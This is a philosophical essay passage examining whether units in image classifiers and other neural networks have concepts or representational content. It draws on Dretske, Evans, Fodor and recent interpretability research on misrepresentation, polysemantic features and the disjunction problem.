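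Dretske's example of going from one form to the other is a speedometer connected to a device that plays four tones. The speedometer registers any whole speed from 0 to 99 mph. The lowest tone sounds from 0 to 14, the next from 15 to 24, the third from 25 to 49 and the highest from 50 to 99. If all the speeds are equally likely, the speedometer carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. The third tone sounds for 25 of the 100 speeds, so it carries log₂ (100/25), or 2 bits, and the average over all four tones is about 1.7 bits. This loss of information makes the process a kind of classification, because the device treats 32 mph and 43 mph as the same. Dretske thought that using concepts basically meant ignoring differences in this way.

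The dog head unit does something similar when it discards the direction the head faces. But its activation still varies with other details of the picture. Dretske defines the information a signal carries in digital form as the most specific information it carries. For an activation of exactly 1.5, that would be a long list of the kinds of picture that produce 1.5, rather than "dog".

Even perfect digital coding would not be enough. Dretske says in a note that the device with the tones neither sees nor knows how fast the car is going, and in the text he emphasises that it cannot learn. If a driver needed a signal for speeds between 30 and 35 mph, the speedometer would already carry the information, but the device could never come to use it. He contrasts this with a child who doesn't yet know what daffodils are. She may have better eyesight than her teacher and so get more information from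 the flowers, but she lacks a way of recoding that information so that all daffodils, and only daffodils, get the same response. Similarly, monkeys can learn to pick the larger of two rectangles whatever their actual sizes, but they have great difficulty learning to pick the middle one of three. They can presumably see that the first is larger than the second and the second larger than the third, so the information is there in what they see, but they can't extract it.

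In his later summary of the book, Dretske describes successful learning of this kind. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects the child's answers until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. That structure is the child's concept of a bird, and it has this content because the learning developed it to carry this information. The child must also be responding to the right properties. All water contains oxygen, so every sample used to teach a child the concept of water also carries information about oxygen. To find out which concept the child has learned, we can test the child on rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water.

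Much of this could be true of a trained network. InceptionV1 also learned from examples and corrections, and researchers can test it on wolves or toy dogs, much as one would test the child on rust. Its weights stay fixed after training, which is compatible with Dretske's description of learning a concept as a more or less permanent change. But the corrections concerned only the final categories, such as breeds of dog, and not whether the network was right about a dog's head. So if training gave the network any concepts in Dretske's sense, concepts of breeds are better candidates than a concept of whatever the dog head unit detects. Dretske also required beliefs to help guide behaviour together with desires and purposes, and an image classifier has nothing that clearly corresponds to either.

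### The generality constraint

Dretske's requirements are mostly about how a structure came to respond as it does. Evans's generality constraint is about what a thinker can do with a concept. He argued that thinking that Rex is hungry takes two separate abilities, one for thinking of Rex and one for thinking of something as hungry. Someone who can also think that Tom is asleep must therefore be able to think that Rex is asleep and that Tom is hungry. They only have to be able to entertain these thoughts, not believe them.

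Infants seem to represent things without meeting Evans's constraint. In an experiment by Renée Baillargeon (1987), infants a few months old watched a screen rotate through 180° until they lost interest. They became interested again when the screen seemed to pass through an object in its way. Elizabeth Spelke takes such results to show that infants have a concept of an object. But the abilities involved may be confined to tracking objects, in which case infants can't combine them freely with whatever else they can represent. If so, the infants' representations are nonconceptual for anyone who accepts Evans's constraint.

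Philosophers disagree about how freely thinkers must be able to recombine their concepts. Elisabeth Camp argues that the constraint has no exceptions, so anyone with the relevant concepts should be able to grasp even the thought that Caesar is a prime number. *The Generality of Particular Thought* rejects Evans's strong version and argues for a weaker one. Peacocke defines concepts as the parts of what we can judge or believe, and holds that it takes a further argument to show that they obey the constraint.

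Peacocke suggests another mark of concepts, that the evidence for applying them is open-ended. An animal might rely only on sight and its memory of the area to represent three objects as being in a straight line. A child who has the concept can also lay a ruler along the objects, and will accept any other method that turns out to work. A unit in an image classifier is much more like the animal, because new kinds of evidence for dogs can affect it only through its fixed connections to the previous layer. Large language models come closer to the child, since they can treat paw prints, a bark in the night or a vet's bill in a story as signs of a dog. A direction that became active in all these cases would be a better candidate for a concept than the dog head unit.

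Strictly speaking, no single unit could meet either requirement, because a unit has only one number to vary and the generality constraint is about how two or more abilities combine. A dog unit could at most be part of one of those abilities.

### Representing without any concepts

If InceptionV1 has no concepts, can any of its units have content? Philosophers have debated the same question about animals. The autonomy thesis holds that a creature can be in states with nonconceptual content even if it has no concepts. One could reject this thesis and still accept nonconceptual content, for example by holding that we see shades we have no concepts for, but only because we have other concepts.

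Peacocke argued against the thesis in 1992, on the grounds that a creature with no concepts couldn't represent space. He thought that to represent where things are, a creature needs at least some grasp of a world that doesn't depend on its present view. To have this, it must build a map of its surroundings, update it and recognise places when it returns to them. That involves tracking its own position on the map, which Peacocke thought would take at least a rudimentary concept of itself, of the kind we express with "I".

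In a 1994 reply, Bermúdez accepted that knowing where things are is connected to knowing where one is, but denied that this requires a concept of oneself. An animal could keep track of its position through what he called a nonconceptual point of view. According to *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, he also wanted to explain how a newborn with only nonconceptual states can develop into someone who uses concepts, which would be impossible if having those states required concepts. Peacocke at first maintained his position, though he conceded that there might be more than one form of nonconceptual content. He later argued that some of what we see has the same content as what cats, dogs and infants see, and that they may have no concepts. In his view, they represent an objective world without conceiving of it as objective. By 2002 he had come to agree with Bermúdez that the abilities in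 his argument don't require a concept of the first person.

Evans himself accepted the thesis, but with a restriction. Bermúdez and Macpherson explain in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* that he thought a state could carry information about the direction of a sound without any concepts, provided that it guided the animal's behaviour, as when a rat swims towards the sound. But the state was an experience only if it fed into a system that thinks and applies concepts. His example was blindsight, in which people say they see nothing in part of their visual field but guess what is there much better than chance. Bermúdez and Macpherson think that the information fails to reach the patients' reasoning because they don't experience it, rather than the other way round, and so the case doesn't show that experience depends on reasoning.

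Dretske agreed with Evans on this point. He wrote that "a system that cannot know cannot see". His reason was that a state counts as sensory only if its function is to supply information to something that can turn that information into knowledge. A unit could therefore carry plenty of information about dogs even if the network doesn't see dogs.

An indicator theorist who thinks that an image classifier has no concepts but that its units have content needs the autonomy thesis to be true. But the thesis could be true without the units representing anything. Peacocke and Bermúdez, who disagreed about the thesis, both thought that representing places required updating a map as one moves, and Evans required a link with behaviour. InceptionV1 receives one picture at a time and does not move. But these conditions concern the representation of space, and someone could hold that representing what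 kind of thing is in a picture is less demanding.

McDowell's more general objection is that only people, and not parts of people, literally have states with content. When scientists say that an early stage of vision represents an edge, he thinks the content is only "as if". John Searle reached the same conclusion by a different argument. This objection is more damaging for networks than for brains, because a brain belongs to a person whose thoughts have real content, while an image classifier isn't part of any person, so all its content would be "as if". William Ramsey has separate doubts about whether detectors represent.

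The usual reply is that vision scientists explain what people see by what these states represent, and that philosophers such as Tyler Burge, Frances Egan and Bermúdez have given accounts of how such explanations work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this practice considerable weight. The practice shows that it is useful to describe the states as representing things. Without these descriptions, Marr's theory would be a series of subtractions, with no account of why these particular subtractions help anyone to see. But McDowell could agree that the descriptions are useful and still deny that they are literally true, so scientific practice can't settle the dispute without a theory of content.

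All of this assumes that having a concept takes more than telling things apart. On the most minimal view, something has the concept of a dog if it can tell dogs from everything else, so no system could reliably detect dogs without having the concept. Richer views also require understanding what would count as evidence that something is a dog, and the richest require being able to defend the judgement in words. Bermúdez and Macpherson hold a view of this last kind, on which no creature without language has concepts. Whether a network has a concept of dogs therefore depends much more on what we decide to call a concept than on any experiment, though we can test which of these abilities the network has.

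### Two accounts of concepts in networks

Most researchers who say that networks learn concepts mean something close to the minimal view. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, adopts an explicitly undemanding view, on which concepts are abilities that don't require consciousness or even mental states. He distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its connections to other concepts, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. A network can show that it has the extension of "cat" by responding in the same way to all cats. To have some of the meaning, it must also represent some of the connections. Räz thinks there is evidence that networks do this, such as a network that developed an airplane detector while learning to recognise pictures of airfields and hangars.

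This is more than discrimination but less than Evans required. A connection from a "fur" unit to a "cat" output means that fur counts as evidence for a cat. It doesn't give the network a way to represent a cat without fur or fur on a chair, both of which someone with the two concepts can easily think about.

According to Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, part of a network represents a learned concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He means "represents" in the way the letter m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, not in the way a thought represents something. Part of a network could therefore meet his conditions even if McDowell were right.

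Freiesleben concludes that individual units probably don't represent human concepts. Much of his evidence comes from network dissection, a method David Bau and colleagues developed to compare the part of a picture where a unit is most active with the part people have marked as, say, an airplane. The score is the area the two parts share divided by the total area they cover. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, and Freiesleben points out that even their best examples reached only about 0.3. In one network they matched as many as 37 units with "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced the network's accuracy on a category by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

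These numbers are less decisive than they look. Suppose a unit is active for every dog, but only over the dog's head, and the head makes up a fifth of the area that people marked as "dog". Its score would be 0.2, even though it responds to every dog. We should also expect removing units to have little effect if many units have the same function. Freiesleben thinks that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference too, but the losses needn't add up, and the network might perform well until the last few were removed. His evidence counts against the idea that each concept has its own unit, but not against the idea that directions represent concepts, and he thinks that networks may learn both human concepts and concepts that no human has.

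### Concept cells and CLIP

The most striking candidates for concepts in single cells are in the human brain. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to different photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, and also to a drawing of her and to her written name. The pictures and the written name have very little in common visually. Researchers later called such neurons concept cells, and found some that also respond to a person's spoken name.

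In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe similar units in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. One unit responds to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character and to pictures of the word "spider". The finding was surprising at the time, but such features are now familiar. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in one of the company's language models that was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. As Räz notes, Goh and colleagues also found many polysemantic units in CLIP, including one that responded to both cats and cars.

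Units like these ignore many more irrelevant differences than the dog head unit does, and so come closer to the digital coding that Dretske had in mind. But they may ignore some relevant differences too. A neuron that responds in the same way to Halle Berry and to her name doesn't distinguish the woman from the name. This kind of confusion led CLIP to misclassify objects. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the network classified the apple as an iPod. Anyone who has the concept of an iPod knows that a label reading "iPod" isn't one.

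Later brain recordings raise a related doubt. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) showed patients pictures that combined a person with a place, such as a famous landmark. Some neurons that had responded to only one of the two began to respond to the other as well, after very few presentations. This could be how people remember meeting someone in a particular place. But a neuron that responds to both a person and a landmark looks more like part of a network of associations than like the concept of that person.

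### A test of recombination

Even perfect invariance wouldn't show that such a unit meets the generality constraint. A network might have four perfect detectors, for dogs, foxes, red things and grey things. All four would be active both for a picture of a red dog beside a grey fox and for a picture of a grey dog beside a red fox, so the network couldn't determine from their activations which animal is red. It could have an extra detector for each combination, such as red dogs or grey foxes, but a thousand kinds of animal and a thousand properties would then require a million detectors, and the network would have none for a combination that had never appeared in its inputs.

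We need to find out whether the network has separate, reusable abilities that it can combine. One could take ten animals and ten properties, which make a hundred combinations, and leave twenty combinations out of training while keeping every animal and every property in the other eighty. If the network correctly describes the missing twenty, including in pictures with two animals, it can probably recombine what it has learned. To connect this to a particular feature, one would also have to intervene, for example by replacing the activity that goes with "dog" with the activity that goes with "fox" and leaving everything else alone. If the network's description changes from "a red dog" to "a red fox", and the same happens with every other property, the feature is a good candidate for the ability to represent dogs that Evans's constraint requires. If the replacement works only for some properties,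 the network may meet a weaker version of the constraint, but probably not the unlimited one that Camp defends.

There is some evidence about CLIP, though it concerns the whole network and not its individual units. Thrush and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, gave CLIP and similar models pairs of pictures with pairs of captions that used the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants. People can easily match the captions to the pictures, but none of the models did much better than chance. So CLIP was poor at representing how things were related to each other, even though it had units that responded to people and characters across photographs, drawings and names. More recent models are much better at such tasks, so the limitation doesn't apply to neural networks in general, but CLIP's results show that a network can have invariant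 detectors without being able to recombine what they detect.

### Whose concept the label expresses

The pictures that activate an "airplane" unit may also fit other descriptions. Räz suggests that where we see a plane, the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Automatic methods such as network dissection can choose only from a fixed list of concepts that people have supplied. If the network groups pictures in a way that no one has a word for, the method will still return the nearest word on its list.

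If a network's content is nonconceptual, a label for it can be correct even though the network lacks the concept. But the label must still be faithful, and it can be unfaithful even when it picks out the right things. Peacocke's example is a square standing on one corner, which people can see as either a tilted square or an upright diamond. "Square" and "regular diamond" apply to exactly the same shapes but describe different ways of seeing them. If a unit were active for all these shapes, its record of activity would fit both labels equally well, so a researcher who labeled it "square" would be adding something the record doesn't contain.

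Someone who has the concept of a dog knows that dogs have puppies, that a dog is still a dog when it is out of sight, and that a fox isn't a dog however much it looks like one. The responses of InceptionV1's dog unit are not evidence that the network represents any of this. Marr had the concept of a zero-crossing, but most of the people whose vision he used it to describe did not. Similarly, the researcher who labeled the unit a "dog detector" may be using a concept that the network lacks.

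## Error and rival contents

Whether or not InceptionV1 has a concept of a dog, the label "dog detector" implies that the unit makes a mistake when it responds to a fox. If content comes from indication alone, no such mistake is possible. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, gave this objection its best-known form. (Dretske and Stampe both worked at the University of Wisconsin.)

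### Why pure indication rules out error

Fodor's target was what he called the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, goes through the argument step by step. For a fox to make the dog unit misrepresent something, three statements have to be true:

1. The fox activates the unit.
2. The unit's content is "dog".
3. The fox is not a dog.

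On this theory, a unit's content covers whatever activates the unit. If a picture of a fox activates a unit that we thought represented "dog", its content must instead be "dog or fox", so the unit was right. The same applies to every other surprising picture, so any reason for thinking that a response is a mistake becomes a better reason for thinking that we had the content wrong.

Cummins argues that we can make any connection between a cause and the state it produces reliable by describing the case in more detail. If he is right, we can't exclude foxes on the grounds that they activate the unit too unreliably. This is especially easy for a network like InceptionV1, which does the same arithmetic every time, so a picture that activates the unit once will always activate it. Some mistakes are also systematic. If someone always mistakes shrews for mice, shrews cause the same state as reliably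 as mice do.

Failures to respond stop counting as errors in a similar way. The unit in the earlier example fired on 450 of 500 dogs. To call the other 50 cases mistakes, we need a reason to reject the content "dog of the kind that activates this unit", which would make the unit's silence correct. To exclude contents like this, the crude theory has to require that all dogs, and only dogs, activate the unit. Fodor admitted that it would be absurd to expect this of any real mind.

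It is easy to say what counts as a mistake for a machine that people use. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a vending machine that accepts US quarters and occasionally accepts a worthless metal slug. Accepting the slug is an error because the makers and owners want quarters. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where it can't distinguish the local quarter-balboa from a US quarter, and the new owner wants quarter-balboas. Accepting a US quarter is now the error, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Researchers can supply a standard of correctness for a unit in the same way, but on an indicator theory, the standard has to come from the unit's own relations to the world.

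### The disjunction and distality problems

The disjunction problem concerns which kinds of thing belong to the content, for example only dogs or foxes as well. The distality problem concerns how far from the unit the content lies. A dog reflects light, a camera turns the light into pixel values, and the pixel values activate the unit, so all of these are causes of its activity. The content might be "dog", "dog-shaped image" or just "one of the pixel patterns that activate this unit". These candidates disagree about which responses are mistakes:

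| The unit is active for | "dog" | "dog or fox" | "dog-shaped image" | "pixel pattern that activates it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photograph of a dog | right | right | right | right |
| a photograph of a fox at an odd angle | wrong | right | right | right |
| a dog-like image that researchers generated | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| a photograph of a car, because a researcher set the activation by hand | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

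The last case is an error under all four candidate contents. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses this kind of case in its definition of a representation, which requires that misrepresentation be possible and explains this as the possibility of intervening on the activations. That requirement seems too easy to meet. A researcher can set any activation in any network to any value, so the requirement excludes nothing, and it doesn't determine which of the four contents the unit has.

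The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example of an unwanted cause. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of dogs, but the thought is about dogs, not the question. The features of a text-only language model are ordinarily activated this way, by text rather than by the things the text is about. If one of them represents dogs, it represents something that is never in the model's input.

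Dretske illustrated the distality problem with bacteria that steer by tiny magnets towards water with little oxygen. Southern bacteria have their magnets reversed, so if someone moves one to the North Atlantic, it swims to the surface, where the oxygen kills it. The bacterium is in error if the position of its magnets represents the direction of oxygen-free water, but not if the position represents only the direction of the magnetic field. In that case, even a bar magnet held nearby couldn't cause an error.

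Dretske thought that nothing rules out the second description for such a simple organism, but that something could for a more complex one. Suppose an organism also has a temperature sensor, and either sensor can activate an inner state that makes it swim. That state reliably accompanies oxygen-free water, but not a magnetic direction or a temperature. Someone could still say that it represents "this magnetic direction or that temperature", so Dretske added that an organism that learns keeps acquiring new cues, and no fixed list covers them all.

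Dretske's argument doesn't help much with InceptionV1. Its dog unit responds to many cues, such as snouts and fur, but the weights don't change after training, so the set of pixel patterns that activate the unit is fixed, though enormous. A network that kept learning while in use would suit his argument better.

Some rival contents are even harder to exclude because they always occur together. Wherever there is a cow, there are also undetached parts of a cow, an example that goes back to W. V. Quine. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, an online discussion among philosophers, Frances Egan argued that no existing theory determines which of these contents a representation has. Dan Ryder replied that the best causal explanations refer to whole objects, in biology as in physics, where nobody says that protons attract electrons by means of undetached proton parts. Eric Thomson suggested showing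 an animal a film of a rabbit coming apart and joining up again, to see whether one or two of the brain's object trackers become active. A similar experiment on a network could show whether it treats the parts as one thing. But it could only distinguish contents that would lead to different responses to some possible film, and philosophers can invent others that wouldn't.

### Dretske's dilemma

The strict and weak definitions of indication deal with these rivals in opposite ways. On the strict definition, a state must accompany its content perfectly while the system is learning. This excludes foxes from the content if none activated the state during learning. Error is then possible only after learning, when the system meets something that wasn't in its learning environment. Buckner objects that few environments offer perfect signs of anything interesting, and that experts go on improving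 for decades, so there may be no period after learning in which error could occur.

If a weaker correlation is enough, mistakes are possible during learning, but the state then correlates with several conditions at once. Buckner's example is a state that makes a bird peck, which correlates with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Suppose the bird pecks at 100 specks, of which 95 are flies and 5 are bits of ash. When the state occurs, a speck is present 100% of the time and a fly 95% of the time. The reward, which the bird learns from, follows 100% of the flies and 95% of the specks. "Speck" is the better candidate by correlation with the state, and "fly" is the better candidate by correlation with the reward, so a theory has to specify which correlation matters.

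Training a network leaves a similar choice open. Each correction changes the weights by an amount that depends on the image and the right answer. If every dog-shaped image in the training set shows a dog, the corrections are the same whether we describe the network as learning to respond to dogs or to dog-shaped images.

### Normal conditions

An indicator theory can allow for error by letting only some of a state's causes determine its content. Stampe's version counts only what causes the state under normal conditions. A tree with twelve rings is twelve years old if the weather has been normal, but a very bad year may leave no ring. Similarly, we could say that a state represents whatever causes it in good light, at close range and with nothing in the way. If foxes cause the state only in fog, the responses to foxes are errors, as are any caused by drugs or electrodes.

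The distality problem remains, because even in good light a dog causes the state through an image on the retina. Fodor also asked why the content should be "dog" and not "dog in good light". And even if the state means "dog" in good light, we could still say that it means "dog or fox" in fog, in which case a response to a fox in fog would be correct.

Normal conditions are also hard to define. We can't define them as the conditions in which the system makes no mistakes, since that assumes we already know its content. Cummins thinks that for minds, this circularity is unavoidable. A cat is certain to make someone think of a cat only if the person is paying attention, knows the right things and draws the right conclusions, all of which involve content. Circularity is less of a problem for an image classifier, because we can define normal conditions for a photograph by its brightness, its sharpness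 and how much of the frame the animal fills.

But if we keep raising the standard for brightness until no fox activates the unit, we have chosen the standard to get the answer "dog". A less arbitrary standard would count pictures as normal if they resemble those in the training set. This excludes the images that researchers generated, but not foxes, because InceptionV1 learned to recognise several species of fox. If clear photographs of foxes activate the dog unit, someone who defines content by normal conditions should probably conclude that the unit's content is broader, such as "member of the dog family".

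### The learning period

In his 1981 book, Dretske used learning to determine which of several rival contents a state has. On his account, once a teacher's corrections have given a child a state that responds only to dogs, any later response of that state to a fox is a mistake.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. According to Dennett, he asked whether a whistle blows when practice ends and the real game starts. For a network, the last change to the weights is something like that whistle. But developers often train a finished network further on new material. A response to a picture could then count as a mistake between two rounds of training, yet help to determine the content if the same picture came up in the second round.

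Fodor's other objection is more serious. Suppose the child sees a fox for the first time just after the lessons end, and it activates the state. It would also have activated the state if it had turned up just before the end. So we could equally say that the child learned to respond to dogs and foxes but hadn't yet met a fox. Dretske can't easily reply that only what actually happened during the lessons matters, because he required indication to be lawful, and laws cover what would have happened as well as what did. If the state would have responded to a fox all along, the absence of foxes was an accident, just as it may be an accident that all the spheres in some place are plastic. If we say that the child learned "dog" because that is what the teacher had in mind, the content comes from the teacher.

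We can carry out Fodor's thought experiment on a network by saving a copy just before the last change to the weights and showing it the fox. Because a single change is usually tiny, the copy will almost certainly respond as the finished network does. The unit in the earlier example fired on 60% of foxes, so even if it made no errors on a training set without foxes, adding ten foxes at the end of training would have produced about six false alarms.

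InceptionV1's training images included foxes. If any of them activated the dog unit during training, the unit never had the perfect correlation with dogs that Dretske requires. The network was corrected whenever it labeled a fox as a dog, but training could have fixed the label by changing later weights while the unit kept responding to foxes. Dretske could count only training that ends in a perfect correlation, but Cummins points out that there may be no such cases of learning.

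### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and later revised, compares the connections between a state and its causes. Suppose someone sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Cows can cause this person's "horse" thoughts only because horses do, whereas horses would cause them even if cows never did. Applied to dogs, the theory is that a state represents them if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause the state;
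2. anything else that actually causes the state does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds now, and is not merely a fact about how the connections arose.

The third condition is there because of cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because food already made them salivate. Salivating at a bell doesn't represent food. With this condition, the theory seems to give the right answer about foxes. If dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still cause it in someone who had learned to recognise foxes.

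Cummins shows that this depends on how we imagine the connections breaking. Suppose that dogs and foxes both cause the state by looking doggy. If doggy looks stop causing the state, neither animal will cause it. If foxes stop looking doggy, only dogs will cause it. If dogs stop looking doggy, only foxes will. We get Fodor's result only if we imagine the connection to dogs breaking in the first way and the connection to foxes breaking in the second. Cummins admits that he can't prove this is illegitimate, but he doubts that such a complicated condition could explain why the state means "dog".

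We could try to break a unit's connections to dogs and foxes by training the network further. If the pictures of dogs and foxes differ in a way the network can use, further training could probably make the unit ignore either animal and keep responding to the other. If they don't, the unit will lose both responses or neither. In neither case is there a one-way dependence between the connections. Fodor could reply that retraining changes too much to be a fair test, but then he would need to say which changes are fair without mentioning what the unit represents.

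Kinds that nobody can tell apart cause trouble for a similar reason. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but for a long time people couldn't distinguish them and called both jade. If jadeite stopped causing their "jade" thoughts, nephrite would stop as well, and vice versa. Neither connection is more basic, so the thoughts can't represent either mineral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can't represent jade in general either, because the connection between jade and the thoughts would break if either mineral's connection did.

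Another difficulty comes from the causal steps between a dog and the state it causes. Suppose, unrealistically, that there is only one way for a dog to look. Dogs cause the state only because this look does, but the look would still cause the state if dogs changed their appearance. So by Fodor's conditions the content is the look. In reality dogs have many looks, sounds and smells, so no single connection is basic, and the state may have no content at all. Fodor gave two reasons why his theory doesn't make thoughts be about sensory stimulation, but Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute both in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. In InceptionV1 every influence on a unit passes through the pixels, so the problem applies to all its units.

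Adams and Aizawa had earlier argued that a well-placed electrode could cause almost any brain state, whether or not dogs can also cause it. This breaks the second condition, since the electrode's effect doesn't depend on the effect of dogs. Researchers routinely do the same to networks by setting activations by hand. If someone cuts the dog unit's connections to earlier layers, dogs will no longer activate it, but setting its activation to 1.5 will still have the same effect on later layers.

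The second condition mentions only what actually causes the state, so a defender could say that electrodes don't matter for most people, who have none. But then a feature could represent dogs only until a researcher first set its activation by hand. We could avoid this by considering only causes that act through the normal inputs. This restriction is easy to define for a network, but it brings back normal conditions and doesn't solve the problem with the pixels.

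### A horse feature and a cow at night

Wentworth and Petersen, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp*, argue that interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have mostly overlooked the problem of error. They imagine a network that removes noise from pictures and contains a direction for horses. When the network receives a noisy picture of a cow at night, the horse direction becomes active and the network restores the picture as if it showed a horse. A researcher looking for a direction that is active if and only if there is a horse would reject this one, or might call it polysemantic, with one meaning for horses and another for cows at night. But the direction may mean only "horse", and the network may have mistaken the cow for one.

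The same pictures activate the direction whether it represents horses and responds to cows at night by mistake, or represents both. Polysemantic features exist, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) attributes them to superposition and accidental overlap. Those causes suit a unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common. Cows at night look like horses, so an error is more plausible there. But the resemblance doesn't settle whether it is an error, since a network might use one feature for both animals because they look alike.

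Superposition can also cause errors that have nothing to do with resemblance. In the earlier example of five directions in a pentagon, two conditions together made the direction for an absent third condition read 0.62. It seems more reasonable to call this reading an error than to say that the direction means "the third condition, or the other two together", since the network performs well only because such combinations are rare.

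Comparing several networks won't reveal errors either. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss the claim that large networks come to represent the world in the same way because there is only one world to represent. The evidence comes from measuring whether different networks treat the same inputs as similar. Landau and Keren object that such measures can't distinguish a correct representation from an error. Two networks that both treat cows at night like horses would agree perfectly, and both might be wrong.

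Wentworth and Petersen suggest asking what training optimised the direction to do. This approach relies on functions, and Wentworth isn't convinced that it is the right one. Commenters on their article proposed several alternatives.

### Predictions, corrections and wider labels

One commenter would judge the horse direction by the predictions that follow from its activity. Suppose someone sees a shape in a dark field and is about to point a flashlight at it. If they confidently expect a horse and the light shows a cow, they were wrong. If they gave equal chances to brown fur and black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe their state, and they made no mistake. This test doesn't require a training history, and it can be applied to the network that removes noise because we can compare the picture it restores with the original.

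Judging error by a system's own predictions works less well for a classifier, whose only prediction is a category. A language model's predictions are about text, and Petersen points out that a model that writes "Santa exists" may be predicting the next words very well, so by that standard it has made no error. We can call the sentence false because we know what it means in English, but then we are not using the model's own standard.

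Another commenter proposed using later corrections to identify errors. If a person's horse detector responds to a cow at night, a friend might say, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns." If the detector then stops responding to cows at night, the earlier response was a mistake. If it keeps responding to them because that is useful, it detects horses, and also cows at night. Buckner has developed a theory of this kind, in which a representation's content is whatever the system tends to track better as it learns from failed predictions. The theory allows for mistakes during learning because the way the system learns from them shows what the representation's content is.

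Someone could make two copies of a network, then train one to stop responding to cows at night and the other to respond to them more strongly. If we apply the theory to whatever training comes next, it oddly implies that the horse direction had different contents in the two copies before this training, when they were exactly alike. Buckner avoids this result by appealing to what the system tends to learn from its own failed predictions. But a network with fixed weights has no such tendency, so on his theory its features may have no content of this kind.

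A different reply is that the researcher should have considered more labels. If the direction is active for horses and for cows at night, "looks like a horse" fits all the cases and leaves no error to explain. This is often a better label, but it makes the content what Buckner calls modest, meaning close to what the system can discriminate. The network still treated a cow as a horse. If the direction correctly represented that the picture looked like a horse, the error came later, when the network treated looking like a horse as being one. And if "looks like a horse" just means "activates this direction", the label can never be false.

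One commenter noted that the network could recognise horses without a horse feature if it had enough features for things like "horse or night cow or submarine". Suppose one feature is active for horses and cows at night, another for horses and submarines, and a third for horses and the legs of tarantulas. A later unit with a weight of 1 from each and a constant of −2 has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 for a horse. For any of the other things alone, the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so the unit stays at 0. A feature's response to something other than a horse is not an error here, because the network relies only on the combination of all three features.

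### Telling a mistake from a second content

Before deciding between these possibilities, researchers have to check that they have found the right direction. A sparse autoencoder may produce a "cat" direction that also responds to raccoons because of its own training, even though the network it describes always distinguishes the two. If a direction found by another method doesn't respond to raccoons, or if later layers respond very differently to cats and raccoons, the error may come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

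We can also look at what the network does after the feature becomes active. If a cow at night has the same effects as a horse, so that the restored picture has a mane and a horse's head, the activation looks like an error. If the feature has two contents, we would expect later layers to use other features to distinguish the animals and restore each correctly. The feature could also be wrong but corrected by later layers, so that the network as a whole makes no mistake. In that case, those layers should reduce the effects of the horse feature rather than use it to restore the cow.

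An intervention can help to separate these cases. Suppose the average error in restored pictures of cows at night is 0.20. If we set the horse feature to zero and the error falls to 0.12, the feature was making the restorations worse. If the error rises to 0.31, the network was using the feature to restore cows. The feature's response could still be a mistake, because treating a cow as a horse may be better than treating it as a bush. To test this, we could replace the horse feature's activity with the activity that a cow in daylight produces. If the error then falls below 0.20, the original response was probably a mistake that happened to be useful.

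We can also test the feature by brightening the picture. If the feature still responds to cows in clear daylight, "horse or cow" becomes more plausible. If it stops responding, that rules out "horse or cow" but not "horse or dimly lit cow", which doesn't include brightly lit cows. To distinguish "horse or dimly lit cow" from "horse", we have to see what the network does with the cow in dim light.

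Further training provides limited evidence about content, because a good detector may keep giving false alarms. Dennett's example is the circuitry that makes fish and many other animals sensitive to vertical symmetry. Before there were buildings, the most striking symmetrical thing an animal could see was usually another animal facing it, so detecting symmetry is a quick way to notice that something is looking. The circuitry also responds to harmless symmetrical patterns, but a fish loses little by fleeing from a few of them. More experience might not remove these responses, even if the content is "something is looking at me". Dennett thinks that when two descriptions of the content, such as this one and "vertical symmetry", are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right.

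One commenter suggested studying such detectors in small networks trained for the purpose. Researchers could give a network a noisy signal and a reward that falls much more for a missed horse than for a false alarm. The network should develop a feature that often responds when there is no horse, and researchers could check whether their tests classify it as a horse feature that errs or as a feature with a second content. They would have to check that the false alarms served no other purpose in the network. Even a successful test would leave the distality problem open, because a network that only restores pictures should produce the same pixels for a horse and for a perfect replica of one.

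## Functions acquired through selection or training

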